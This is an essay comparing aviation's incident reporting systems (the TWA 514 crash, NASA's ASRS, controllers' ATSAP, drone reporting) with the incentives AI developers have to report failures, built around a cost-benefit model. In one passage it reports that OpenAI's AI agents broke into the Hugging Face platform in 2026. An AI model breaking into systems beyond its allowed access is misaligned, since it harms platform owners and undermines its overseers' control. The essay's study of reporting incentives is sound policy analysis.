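# Shared fate and the motive to report: aviation compared with AI development

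## Incident reporting and the idea of shared fate

Incident reporting is the practice of telling other people about a failure, including one that hurt nobody, so that they can avoid repeating it. Civil aviation in the United States has had a national reporting system since 1976, set up after the crash of Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514. People who draft rules for artificial intelligence (AI) now cite that system as an example. But a pilot sits in the aircraft whose faults she reports, while the engineers who build an AI system are seldom among the people it harms. That difference may affect who reports failures.

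### TWA Flight 514

Flight 514 left Indianapolis for Washington National Airport on the morning of 1 December 1974. High crosswinds had halted landings at National, so the crew diverted to Dulles. They were at 7,000 feet and 44 miles out when the controller cleared them for an instrument approach to runway 12, without giving an altitude to hold in the meantime. The captain took this as permission to descend straight to 1,800 feet, although the minimum on his approach chart for that stretch was 3,400 feet. He noticed the minimum on the way down, but the crew discussed it and decided the clearance overrode it. The Boeing 727 hit the west slope of Mount Weather, Virginia, about 25 miles from Dulles, at an elevation of about 1,670 feet. All 85 passengers and seven crew died.

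The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates air accidents, blamed the crash on the crew's decision to descend and the unclear air traffic procedures behind it. *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (NTSB, 1975) also describes a flight in October 1974, about six weeks before the crash, in which a crew from another airline flew the same approach and made the same mistake, reaching 1,800 feet about 25 nautical miles out. The airline was United, according to *Boeing 727-231*, a later study of the crash by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs its air traffic control. The United crew landed without trouble, went over the chart on the ground and realised what they had done. In some retellings, such as *Early Warning*, they saw the mountain in good weather and corrected themselves.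 The NTSB's account was written closer to the event and is more worrying, because nothing in it suggests that the crew caught the error in the air.

The pilots told their company, United, which had started a programme that January that let pilots report mistakes without giving their names and promised not to punish them. The airline investigated with some care. Its representative contacted the Dulles tower and came away believing that controllers would in future give this clearance about 30 miles from the airport and would watch the flights on radar when other duties allowed. United also asked several of its own pilots to read the chart, and all of them read it correctly. It decided that it had nothing to recommend to the FAA. It sent its crews a notice reminding them to check the other minimum altitudes before starting down, but nothing went to the pilots of other airlines.

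Both crews shared their passengers' fate, and the one that survived reported the incident, but the report went no further than the airline. One likely reason is that United took the error for a lapse by one crew, because its other pilots had read the chart easily. Another is that the FAA had no formal system through which pilots or controllers could report hazards in approach procedures, so the airline had nowhere obvious to send a warning. Witnesses also told the NTSB that people kept unsafe conditions to themselves because they feared punishment. That fear was probably real across the industry, but it does not explain this case, because the crew had protection from punishment and used it to report the incident.

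Four years earlier, on 1 July 1970, TWA had written to the FAA that pilots and controllers disagreed about what a clearance without an altitude meant, and had called the situation potentially disastrous. The FAA replied that it was studying the problem. That December it cautioned its controllers in an internal notice, which it cancelled the following June. The NTSB listed the FAA's failure to act in time as a contributing factor in the crash. TWA had its own aircraft at risk and had reported the hazard to the right body, but its report did not prevent the crash.

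### Incidents and near misses

An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or could have. A near miss is an incident that did no harm but easily could have, like United's October flight. Reporting means telling someone outside the group that already knows, whether a regulator, a neutral body, other firms, the victims or the public. A firm makes a private fix when it corrects a fault and tells nobody outside. United's notice to its crews was close to a private fix, except that there was also contact with the tower.

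Near misses matter because accidents are hard to learn from. In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, William Reynard, who directed the US reporting system, gave three reasons. Accidents are rare, so investigators have few cases to study. The people who could explain an accident are often dead. Survivors face lawsuits and have good reason not to admit a mistake. Incidents are far more common, the crew survives, and most create no legal claim. A crew can therefore explain why it acted as it did, which wreckage rarely shows.

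Incident reporting depends on crashes having causes in common. *Early Warning* says that the combination of failures behind an accident may well be unique, but the individual failures rarely are. Reynard's staff also saw failures recur. Reports that looked trivial when they arrived sometimes pointed to a serious underlying fault when compared with similar ones, and the staff gave up trying to say which reports were trivial.

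Other dangerous industries have written near misses into their rules. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) gives an example from nuclear power, where reportable incidents include any event that could have disabled the backup system for removing residual heat, even if the system kept working and nobody needed it. Rules for AI are patchier. In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but California officials said the event did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Zaheed Kara, who recounts the case in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, wants mandatory rules to cover near misses. He also wants governments to try safe harbours, which would protect firms that report early and candidly.

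### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

In May 1975 the FAA opened its own reporting programme, which offered to waive discipline for people who reported promptly, but pilots and others were wary of confessing to the agency that could take away their licences. The FAA then asked NASA to take over, since NASA researched how people make errors in flight and had no power to punish anyone. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began work on 15 April 1976. Its designers wanted it to be voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent, and NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) lists the same four principles. The FAA pays for most of the system. To keep the staff independent, NASA does not let ASRS analysts hold continuing jobs with the FAA or the airlines.

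Anyone in the aviation system can file a report. The form has a strip at the top for the reporter's name and contact details. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one of them may call the reporter for more details. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter as proof of filing and keeps no copy. The analysts delete anything in the text that could identify a person or a company and destroy the original.

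If a report describes a live hazard, the staff alert whoever can fix it, since the ASRS has no authority to correct anything itself. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* includes a 2023 alert about pavement markings at Los Angeles International Airport that were hard to see in bad weather. The airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge, so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiing area. Selected reports go into a public database, and NASA prints extracts in a monthly newsletter. A chart error that one crew discovers can therefore reach crews at every airline without that crew's employer having to decide to pass it on.

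Reporters also get immunity, a promise not to punish a person who reports an unintentional error, within set limits. It comes in two kinds. Under use immunity, the FAA will not use the report in an enforcement case and will not try to find out who wrote it. Under transactional immunity, the FAA gives up the penalty for the error itself, even if it learns of the error from another source. The current terms are in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021):

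- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the person is unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she learned of it or should have.

The FAA waives only the fine or suspension and may still record a violation. The original 1976 waiver was more generous, but the FAA tightened it in 1979 after a dispute over whether it should exist. Reynard thought a reporting system could conceivably manage without transactional immunity, but he considered use immunity essential.

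The volume has grown enormously. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, counted 1,464 reports in the first quarter of operation. From these the staff issued 130 alerts, of which 108 drew a response and 70 led to some action. By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million, and NASA put the usual intake at more than 10,000 reports a month. (The figure for February 2026 was a little lower, at 8,846.)

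These numbers show that a great many people will report their own mistakes under the right conditions, but not why they do it. Reynard thought people reported both to protect themselves and to make the system safer. A pilot who has strayed from her assigned altitude can get some protection by filing within ten days, whether or not she feels endangered by other pilots who make the same mistake. The totals also do not show how many incidents go unreported, because volunteers are not a representative sample of the people who make errors.

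The ASRS also deals mainly with individuals, and firms are a harder case. Many airlines now run their own programmes, and the FAA gives pilots limited immunity for reporting to their employer through them. NASA's *ASRS*, a paper on the case for confidential reporting, warns that a company may be tempted to suppress information that embarrasses it or helps a competitor. Most of the airline programmes support sharing their data with the national system, which partly addresses this concern. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the ASRS as an example of how confidentiality can encourage reporting. But an AI engineer's employer would be as tempted as an airline to suppress damaging information, and possibly more so.

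### Shared fate

A person or firm shares the fate of the people it serves when the same failure harms both. Shared fate takes three forms. It is bodily for the pilot, who is aboard and can die with the passengers. It is financial for the airline, which loses an aircraft, pays claims and may lose customers. It is also industry-wide, because a crash that makes people afraid to fly reduces ticket sales for every airline, including those that had no part in it.

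A person or firm can have one form without the others, and can have more or less of each. United's conduct in 1974 is consistent with a strong financial stake in its own flights and a weak stake in everyone else's. By warning its own crews, the airline guarded against a crash that it would have had to pay for, while a TWA crash would have cost it much less. However, nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that anyone at United reasoned that way.

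Aviation researchers already use the term "shared fate", but mostly to discuss how carefully people fly. In *Remote control*, Joslin examined plans for pilots on the ground to fly passenger aircraft, or to stand by to take over if the pilot on board falls ill. He reported that remote pilots of uncrewed aircraft have shown a detached attitude to safety and taken needless risks, and he quoted military transcripts in which operators seem only mildly interested as their aircraft fall. Studies have found that remote pilots manoeuvre less aggressively when the control station moves with the aircraft, which gives them some sensation of being aboard.

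That is evidence about how careful people are before a failure, which need not match how willing they are to report it afterward. A careful professional may be too ashamed of a rare mistake to mention it, while a remote pilot who takes risks may describe the resulting crash freely. If shared fate makes people more careful, they will also have fewer incidents to report, so the number of reports may fall even as people become more willing to make them. The share of known incidents that people report is a better measure of willingness, but it is much harder to determine.

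The claim about reporting starts from the idea that people report failures out of self-interest, when they may be the next victims. A pilot who misreads a chart may fly the same approach next month, or ride as a passenger with a colleague who misreads it too, so circulating a warning also protects her. Her airline could lose money if another of its crews repeats the error, and perhaps if a rival's crew does. AI developers mostly lack this motive. An engineer whose chatbot gives a user dangerous advice is not hurt by it, and the firm may lose little money or even earn some from the use that did the damage. In its strongest form, the claim is that AI developers will report a smaller share of the failures they know about than pilots and airlines do, even with equal protection from punishment, because those failures rarely threaten the developers.

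Comparing aviation with AI development cannot by itself show whether shared fate motivates people to report, because pilots have also had immunity and a trusted place to send reports for half a century. Either could explain a gap in reporting on its own. A fairer test would compare people who work in the same aviation system but face different dangers. The ASRS accepts reports from pilots and also from air traffic controllers and drone operators, who stay on the ground.

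## How a person or firm decides whether to report

Pilots, controllers and drone operators face different levels of danger, but they also differ in how closely their work may be recorded or witnessed and in the consequences of admitting a mistake. Measuring shared fate on the same scale as the other reasons for reporting or staying silent helps show how much it adds to the motive to report.

### The terms of the decision

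Suppose someone has noticed a fault. She can make a private fix whatever else she does, so the question is whether to tell anyone outside as well. If she weighed only costs and benefits, she would report when

**s·Δp·H + a + m > c + g**

The terms are:

- **H** is the total harm that a recurrence would do.
- **Δp** is the fall in the probability of a recurrence that reporting brings, beyond what a private fix would achieve.
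- **s** is the exposure share, the fraction of H that falls on the person or firm that decides.
- **a** is the expected penalty for silence, meaning the chance that someone discovers the concealment multiplied by the extra punishment for it.
- **m** is conscience and professional pride, expressed as the largest sum she would give up in order to have reported.
- **c** is the expected cost of disclosure, including time, legal fees, punishment and damage to a career.
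- **g** is the profit lost if the fault becomes known, for instance because customers leave or the firm has to withdraw a product that sells.

Shared fate affects the decision only through s. A cost belongs in c or g only if reporting causes it. If a newspaper is about to reveal the fault, the firm will lose the same customers whether or not it reports, so g is close to zero.

An engineer, her manager and their company can have different values for nearly every term, so it matters who decides. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring developers of the most advanced AI, argues that managers probably put short-term revenue growth ahead of long-term safety. A manager might therefore suppress a report that the company's owners would have wanted to make.

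### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a recurrence would cause a crash that does $1 billion of harm, and reporting lowers the chance of a recurrence by 1 in 100,000. The report is then worth $10,000 to everyone together. A pilot who values her own life at $13 million, or 1.3% of the harm, has a $130 stake in the report.

If reporting costs her only $50 worth of time to fill in a form, she reports. If she also faces $5,000 in expected sanctions, say a one in ten chance of a suspension that would cost her $50,000, she stays silent unless a and m together exceed $4,920. To isolate the effect of her own danger, the example leaves out any penalty for silence. A real pilot who has broken a rule takes a risk by not filing, because she forgoes the FAA's waiver.

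The $130 is also a high estimate, because it assumes that she will be aboard if the failure recurs. If the failure is equally likely to happen to any of a hundred crews, her stake drops to $1.30, and filling in the form is enough on its own to deter her. Her stake does not grow with the size of the aircraft. If a crash did twice as much harm, H would double and her share of it would halve, so her stake would still be $130.

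A controller works on the ground, so s is zero. Suppose a supervisor has a one in two chance of finding the error from recordings, and concealment adds $4,000 to the penalty. Then a is $2,000, and if immunity keeps c at $50, the controller reports despite being in no danger. For a drone operator s is also zero. If the chance of discovery is only 1 in 100, with the same added penalty, a is $40. That is slightly less than the $50 cost of the form, so a little conscience would be enough to make the operator report.

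Next, suppose an AI engineer is thinking of telling a regulator about a dangerous fault in a chatbot. The fault does not threaten her, and nobody is likely to punish her for staying silent. Reporting it carries a 2% chance of losing a job worth $500,000 to her, an expected cost c of $10,000, so only conscience could persuade her to report.

The calculation is different for her firm. Suppose lawsuits would make it pay a fifth of the harm from a recurrence, which gives it a stake of $2,000. It also faces a 1% chance of a $1 million fine if it stays silent, and $50,000 in legal fees if it reports. The fault comes from a feature that earns $50 million, and disclosure would have a one in ten chance of forcing the firm to withdraw it, so the expected loss from withdrawal, g, is $5 million.

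| Who decides | s·Δp·H | a | c | g | m needed for a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with immunity | $130 | $0 | $50 | $0 | None |
| Pilot without immunity | $130 | $0 | $5,050 | $0 | Over $4,920 |
| Controller | $0 | $2,000 | $50 | $0 | None |
| Drone operator | $0 | $40 | $50 | $0 | Over $10 |
| AI engineer | $0 | $0 | $10,000 | $0 | Over $10,000 |
| AI firm | $2,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 | $5,000,000 | Over $5,038,000 |

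Making the AI firm pay for all of the harm would raise its stake only to $10,000, and it would still stay silent, because the failure is so rare. The exposure share matters far more for common harms. For a fault that injures many users, Δp becomes the expected number of recurrences that the report prevents. If a report prevented 100 injuries that cost $1 million each, and the firm would have had to pay a fifth of that, its stake would be $20 million, far more than g.

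### When shared fate changes the decision

Shared fate motivates a private fix more directly than a report. Suppose the pilot studies her chart and cuts her chance of crashing by 1 in 1,000. That is worth $13,000 to her and requires no confession, while reporting adds only $130. An airline can likewise protect itself by warning its own crews but not its rivals', as United did in 1974.

The exception is a fault that the endangered person cannot fix. A pilot can avoid a badly drawn chart or a confusing runway marking once she knows about it, but she cannot correct it for the colleagues she flies with, so she has to tell someone who can. AI developers depend less on outsiders, because they can usually retrain their own models or block certain requests. This gives them less need to report, quite apart from who gets hurt. (A company that builds on another firm's model is closer to the pilot's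 position, since only the other firm can retrain it.)

A small stake can also change the decision only when c is low. Shared fate matters only when c + g exceeds a + m by less than s·Δp·H, which for the pilot is $130. If her expected sanctions are $5,000, she stays silent despite the danger. If her conscience outweighs the trouble of filling in the form, she reports even without the danger. Immunity can therefore lower c enough for shared fate to matter, or so far that she would report without it. An AI engineer who faced the same danger as the pilot would still not report if doing so cost her $10,000.

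A large g can reverse the motive. A firm that suffers from a fault normally wants to fix it, but if the fault is part of what customers pay for, or increases the engagement that brings in revenue, the firm may do better by leaving it in place and hiding it. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) makes a related argument, that commercial incentives may stop AI companies from thoroughly researching or publicising findings that could hurt the adoption of their products.

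Financial shared fate can increase g. Customers who would abandon an airline after a crash may also abandon it after hearing that it nearly had one, so the fear of losing customers can make a firm both more careful about its aircraft and more secretive about their faults.

### The penalty for silence

The economists Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, studied a simpler version of this decision, without shared danger, conscience or lost profits. Someone who has done harm can either confess for a set penalty or wait to see whether the authorities find out. If the chance of detection is one in ten and the full fine is $10,000, silence costs $1,000 on average. A person who is indifferent to risk will confess if the penalty for confessing is no more than $1,000, or, in the inequality's terms, if a is at least as large as c.

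If the authorities set the penalty for confessing at $1,000, the same people will do the harmful thing as before, because their expected punishment has not changed. But the authorities will save money because they no longer have to investigate the people who confess. Confessing also replaces an uncertain penalty with a certain one, which benefits anyone who dislikes risk. Kaplow and Shavell credit Arun Malik with an independent analysis of self-reporting, published in 1993, which dealt with pollution that depends partly on chance.

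All of this requires some chance of detection. Without it, silence carries no penalty, so nobody will accept one for confessing. American factories seem to behave roughly as the theory predicts. They are more likely to disclose breaches of environmental law after a recent inspection, and they tend to disclose minor ones. An inspection probably raises a, while a serious breach usually has a larger c.

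Outsiders often cannot connect a harm to the AI system that caused it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes harms that are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace, and says that many potential harms fall on third parties. When nobody can trace a harm, the firm is unlikely to face consequences for the harm or for hiding it, so both s and a are low.

Aviation's immunity goes further than the discount Kaplow and Shavell analysed, because the FAA waives the fine or suspension completely. In their model, a free pardon for everyone who confessed would remove deterrence, since anyone could break a rule on purpose and then file a report. The FAA limits that danger by restricting the waiver to inadvertent violations. Kaplow and Shavell treated a report as a cheap way to identify an offender. A report to the ASRS may also prevent somebody else's crash, and that benefit can justify giving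 up a good deal of punishment.

### Liability and the decision to look

The inequality applies once somebody knows about a fault, but firms also choose how hard to look for faults. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, showed how liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, can give a firm a reason not to look at all. They began with strict liability, under which a firm pays for its employees' wrongdoing however careful it has been. Monitoring employees deters some wrongdoing, but it also makes the rest easier for the government to detect and prove.

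In their example, five employees of an unmonitored firm each commit an offence, and the government has a one-in-five chance of detecting each offence, so the firm expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three employees offend, but the chance of detection rises to one in two. The firm then expects to pay one and a half fines, plus the cost of monitoring. It therefore does better not to monitor, and raising the fine widens the difference. If the firm profits from the offences, it has even less reason to monitor, because it would lose the profit from the two that monitoring prevents.

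Arlen and Kraakman recommended high penalties with a reduction for firms that monitor, investigate and report. With this reduction, a firm that looks hard for wrongdoing no longer pays more for having found it. They were writing mainly about deliberate misconduct by employees, which differs from an unexpected fault in a chatbot, but they thought the basic structure of their solution also applied to accidents under strict liability.

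When a securities firm records its brokers' telephone calls, the tapes deter fraud, but the government can use them against the firm. An AI developer's test results and chat logs could have the same double effect. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), on insurance for AI systems that act for their users, says that firms and insurers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers and bury the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Its evidence comes from cyber insurance, but it says there is no reason to expect AI to be different. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls the neglect of risks "strategic overlooking" and argues that the rules governing nuclear power prevent it.

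Unlike a pilot, who does not become more likely to die from a fault by inspecting her aircraft more closely, a firm that inspects its product more closely may well make a court more likely to order it to pay. Liability raises s, because the firm bears more of any future harm, but it also raises c if a report gives evidence to people the fault has already injured. In the worked example, the firm's stake in a recurrence was $2,000, and one lawsuit over the original incident could easily cost more.

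### Firms too poor to pay

Liability can raise the exposure share only as far as the firm can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, pointed out that someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000, because that is all they can lose. His example was an electricity company with $100 million in assets and plans for a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The company may build the plant when it should not, and may then spend too little on safety.

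An uninsured firm's exposure share, s, therefore cannot be higher than its assets divided by the harm, H. An AI developer worth $10 billion that could cause a $1 trillion catastrophe has an exposure share of at most 1%, even if courts find it fully liable. That is slightly less than the pilot's share in the example.

Insurance only partly solves the problem. If the person with $30,000 bought cover for the whole $100,000, seven-tenths of his premium would pay for losses he would never have had to bear, so he may reasonably decide not to buy it. People who do buy it may become less careful if the insurer cannot see their precautions. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that compulsory insurance has the same weakness.

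Many AI firms have large revenues but run at enormous losses, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes. Such a firm could probably pay damages for one death but not for a catastrophe, so liability gives it the least incentive to report warning signs of the worst failures. A firm that is short of money may also depend on investors who could withdraw if they learned of a serious fault, which gives it another reason not to report.

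### Safety information as a public good

A safety report is useful to every firm that reads it, and one firm's use doesn't make it less useful to the others. Once the report is public, even firms that have never contributed anything can use it. Economists call such a resource a public good, and they call people who benefit without contributing free riders.

Suppose ten firms each have one fault to report. A report costs the firm that makes it $2 million and saves every firm, including that one, $500,000. If all ten report, each saves $5 million and pays $2 million, so it gains $3 million. But a firm that stays silent while the other nine report gains $4.5 million. Whatever the others do, each firm is $1.5 million better off keeping quiet. If they all reason this way, no firm reports or gains anything.

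*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) describes incident sharing among AI developers as "a classic collective action problem". A developer that reports a failure damages its own reputation, and it cannot trust its competitors to report theirs. The paper suggests that governments could require sharing, or that until they do, developers could disclose incidents anonymously to a trusted third party. Like the ASRS, this would lower c and g while keeping much of the benefit to others. Anonymity may be harder in AI, because only a few firms build the most advanced models and a detailed report could easily reveal which one was responsible.

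Shared fate across an industry gives each firm a good reason to support a reporting rule that binds every firm, but a much weaker reason to report when there is no such rule. If an accident at any of the ten firms would frighten customers away from all of them, each firm bears roughly a tenth of the industry's loss but all of the harm from its own report.

Some information can also do harm if it spreads. If a developer published a working way past its chatbot's safeguards, other people might use it, and Δp would be negative. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) wanted to share general findings widely but restrict sensitive details to trusted technical bodies. They also suggested safe harbours to encourage disclosure, which would lower c.

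### Where the calculation fails

Hardly anyone makes this calculation. *Battle for our Souls* (Arlen and Kornhauser, 2022) drew on psychological evidence that people make most decisions intuitively and care about what happens to others. A pilot who has filed a report after every altitude error may file the next one out of habit, whatever the consequences for her. A pilot who has just missed a mountain may, out of fear, value avoiding a recurrence at far more than $130.

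Loyalty can keep people silent, because a report may get a colleague into trouble or embarrass an employer the reporter admires. One could count loyalty as part of c, but nobody can observe c or m directly, and with the right value of m the inequality fits any decision. The inequality therefore explains one person's choice poorly. It is more useful for comparing groups that have similar professional standards but face different dangers and penalties.

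The terms may affect one another, which complicates even that comparison. People who face the same danger may come to feel they owe each other a warning, so shared fate may also raise m. If so, the pilot's $130 understates the effect of being aboard. A controller who works with pilots every day might develop the same sense of duty without sharing the danger.

Finally, people can report only the faults they notice. The United crew noticed its mistake only after landing. An AI developer may never learn that its chatbot gave someone dangerous advice if the user does not complain. People who could die from a fault have more reason to look for it, so shared fate could increase the number of reports even if it made nobody more willing to report what they know.

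## Who reports in aviation: pilots, controllers and drone operators

Pilots and flight attendants ride in the aircraft whose failures they report, while controllers, mechanics, dispatchers and drone operators work on the ground. If being in physical danger strongly motivates people to report, those aboard should be more willing to do so than those on the ground, after accounting for other differences between the jobs.

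### Reports by occupation

Airline and air taxi pilots, private pilots and flight attendants sent 84% of the reports NASA received in February 2026 (7,415 of 8,846). Controllers, mechanics and dispatchers sent 759, and NASA put the other 672 under "Military/Other".

Those totals depend heavily on how many people do each job. The table compares most of them with rough workforce figures, rounded from federal employment and licensing counts from about 2024. The entry for drone operators is a monthly average for 2021 to 2024.

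| Occupation | Reports in a month | People, roughly | Reports per 1,000 people | Aboard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline and air taxi pilots | 4,695 | 150,000 | 31 | Yes |
| Controllers | 266 | 14,000 | 19 | No |
| Flight attendants | 1,302 | 130,000 | 10 | Yes |
| Private and other general aviation pilots | 1,418 | 650,000 | 2.2 | Yes |
| Mechanics | 260 | 140,000 | 1.9 | No |
| Drone operators | 9 | 416,000 | 0.02 | No |

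The gap in reporting between airline pilots and mechanics is the best support here for the claim about shared fate. Mechanics are also trained professionals whose mistakes can kill everyone on an airliner, but they report about a sixteenth as often as pilots. However, some of the gap must exist because pilots are more likely to learn of their mistakes. A mechanic who leaves a bolt loose may never find out, while a controller usually tells a pilot within minutes that she has strayed from her altitude.

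Other comparisons suggest the opposite. Controllers report about twice as often as flight attendants, who, unlike controllers, would die in a crash. Private pilots have roughly one fatal accident per 100,000 hours, a far higher rate than airline pilots, yet they send far fewer reports, mostly because they fly so little. But even per hour in the cockpit, airline pilots seem to send about twice as many reports, assuming 28 million hours a year of general aviation and 20 million of airline flying with two pilots aboard.

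British private pilots also report less than they should. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *CAA RPAS Safety Reporting Project Discovery Summary Report* (2022) describes under-reporting in general aviation, and says that reports of private aircraft coming too close to others come mostly from controllers. The pilots in those encounters were the ones who could have died. (They may not have seen the other aircraft, of course, while the controller had it on radar.)

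Unlike private pilots, airline pilots have a company safety office to remind them to report, and many can do so through their airline's own scheme, which may pass a copy to NASA. Two pilots in a crew who both want protection for the same mistake must each file, so one incident can produce two reports.

The FAA's waiver of penalties also affects who files. A pilot who has broken a rule has a licence to protect, whereas flight attendants seldom face FAA action over their own mistakes. That may be one reason flight attendants send a third as many reports per head as airline pilots. The waiver cannot fully explain the ranking, because many mechanics also have licences to protect, yet they report very little.

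### Controllers and the Air Traffic Safety Action Program

Controllers provide a better test because their reporting changed sharply while they remained in no danger themselves. Until 2008, the ASRS was the only independent US scheme that took reports directly from controllers. It gave them some protection against FAA discipline, but they supplied only about 1% of its reports. The FAA both employs and regulates controllers, and its relations with their union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), were poor. NATCA's *CFS 2018* (2018) describes the period as "very contentious".

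In July 2008 the FAA and the union began the Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP) as an 18-month trial. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Long Term Success of ATSAP Will Require Improvements in Oversight* (2012) explains how it works. A controller files a report online, and analysts remove identifying details and link it to other reports of the same event. A committee with one member each from FAA management, the union and the FAA office that oversees air traffic safety must then agree unanimously to accept the report. Once they accept it, the FAA cannot discipline the controller, although the committee can recommend extra training. The program does not protect gross negligence or illegal acts.

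NASA began processing copies of ATSAP reports on 12 November 2009. Controllers' share of its intake then rose to about 10%, according to *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)* (Rosenkrans, 2012). NASA received 916 copies in the last seven weeks of 2009, 8,474 in 2010 and 7,826 in 2011. Controllers' direct reports to NASA had peaked at 1,689 in 2006 and fell to 56 in 2011 as controllers moved to ATSAP. With the copies included, the total from controllers rose to about five times that peak. The 10% figure may be too low, because NASA received 219,092 reports from all occupations in 2008–2011, or about 55,000 a year, and the ATSAP copies for 2010 alone equal about 15% of that annual average.

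ATSAP had collected more than 41,000 reports by the end of 2011, and NATCA put the total at over 160,000 in 2018. That is roughly 17,000 a year after 2011, or more than one a year for every controller the FAA employs, though other air traffic staff can file too. NASA's 266 controller reports for February 2026 are well below the 2010 average of about 700 a month, so they are probably only part of what controllers now report.

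Most of the increase in controllers' reports to NASA must have a cause other than more mistakes. Those reports multiplied while the FAA's count of operational errors, in which a controller lets aircraft get closer together than the rules allow, rose by about half, from 1,234 in fiscal year 2009 to 1,887 in 2010. The FAA attributed the rise in errors mostly to better reporting, though it had an obvious interest in that explanation.

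About half of the ATSAP reports about specific events described incidents that were missing from the FAA's official database. Controllers filed 5,279 of these in fiscal year 2011. The controller in the previous section's example reported because a supervisor might find the error in recordings, but these controllers volunteered thousands of incidents that management had apparently not noticed. Auditors examined a sample of 70 and found four in which the controller had discussed the event with a supervisor. Controllers may also have filed in case someone discovered the error later, but they were in no physical danger themselves.

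The Office of Inspector General had several complaints about the scheme:

- Nobody checked the reports of unrecorded incidents, because committee members feared that asking questions at a facility would expose the controller.
- Facility managers who requested data got it back with so much removed that some could not use it.
- A committee accepted a report about a controller who was watching a video player on duty, which the auditors considered a matter for management.
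- Committees assigned extra training in only 108 of about 8,500 cases in fiscal year 2011.

One committee refused to retrain a controller responsible for a serious loss of separation between a light aircraft and a Boeing 737. It cited "a lack of performance history", but the controller had been working that position for only eight days, and it was the first he or she had qualified for. The auditors warned that people might come to see ATSAP as an amnesty.

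These are good reasons to doubt that every extra report made flying safer. They may also explain why there were so many reports, since controllers risked very little by admitting a mistake under ATSAP. Some reports were still useful. Controllers raised 23 of the issues behind NASA's 201 alert bulletins in 2011, including minimum altitudes missing from radar displays and waypoints with similar names. ASRS officials told Rosenkrans that controllers' reports had also become more candid and detailed.

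ATSAP is evidence against the idea that people will report only if they share the danger. Controllers were equally safe before and after 2008, so their own safety cannot explain the rise in reports. The more likely explanation is that they trusted ATSAP, which their union had helped to design and run, more than the protection NASA already offered. Controllers might still report even more if they were aboard the aircraft.

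### Drone operators

Drone operators can get the same immunity as pilots by reporting to the ASRS, and NASA gave them their own form in 2021. Hooey, in *ASRS for Unmanned Aviation Systems*, counted 340 reports from them between April 2021 and June 2024. In October 2024, 415,635 people held remote pilot certificates, so there was about one report for every 1,200 holders in more than three years. About a fifth of the operators who reported had no certificate, so the rate among certificate holders is lower than that.

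Pilots in crewed aircraft sent NASA another 300 reports about drones over the same period, almost as many as the drone operators sent. In one, a crop-spraying pilot who was trying to stay under some power lines swerved to avoid a drone spraying the next field. The aircraft touched the ground and flew on with corn stuck to its wing. The pilot saw no sign of the drone's operator. NASA received several similar reports from crop-spraying pilots and issued an alert.

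One would expect that if danger makes people report, but drone operators sometimes report such encounters too. One operator was mapping an area when the drone's controller warned of an aircraft at a similar height. The operator took manual control, brought the drone down and saw a crop duster pass at about 50 feet. The operator reported it to NASA and said there would have been no warning without the other aircraft's transponder.

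Immunity seems to matter to the drone operators who do file. Of the 259 reports in which they classified the event, 102 were about flying into or out of airspace without permission, 69 were about some other deviation, and only two involved an injury.

The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) receives about 44 reports a month about drones, and only a quarter come from the people flying them. To study why some drone users don't report incidents, it emailed a questionnaire to 277,245 of them in early 2022 and got 32,933 replies. *CAA RPAS Safety Reporting Project Survey Summary and Results* (2022) divides users into the Open category, mostly hobbyists making low-risk flights, and the Specific category, who make riskier flights that need the CAA's authorisation. Among those who answered the question, 1.35% of Open users had ever reported an incident, compared with 8.39% of Specific users.

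One possible explanation is that drone users have few incidents to report. Most Open users flew only a few times a year, and usually for no more than about three hours a month, while an airline pilot may fly 70 or 80 hours a month. Only 591 Open users believed they had seen or been involved in an incident they should have reported but didn't, and 359 had reported one. Among Specific users, 48 believed they had left such an incident unreported, and about 70 had reported one. If nobody belonged to both groups, 38% of Open users and 59% of Specific users who knew of a reportable incident had reported one.

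These percentages are crude because people forget incidents, many never recognise them, and those who answer a regulator's survey are probably more conscientious than those who ignore it. Still, they make drone users look much more likely to report than the number of reports does. They also differ considerably between two groups that are equally safe because both stay on the ground, so something other than danger must explain the difference.

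Drone operators fail to report partly because they don't know when or where to. When the CAA asked about obstacles, 45% of respondents cited having to report to more than one organisation, 38% cited not knowing that an incident needed reporting, and 36% cited not knowing whom to tell. The CAA counted 14 possible reporting routes. 634 Open users had given up on a report because the process was too difficult, nearly twice as many as had ever completed one. American drone pilots may not know about the ASRS. Its drone page had 14,486 visits in 2023, and about 1,100 people subscribed to its drone newsletter. Reports involving drones rose from 180 in 2022 to 208 in 2023, with 137 in the first half of 2024, which is consistent with growing awareness.

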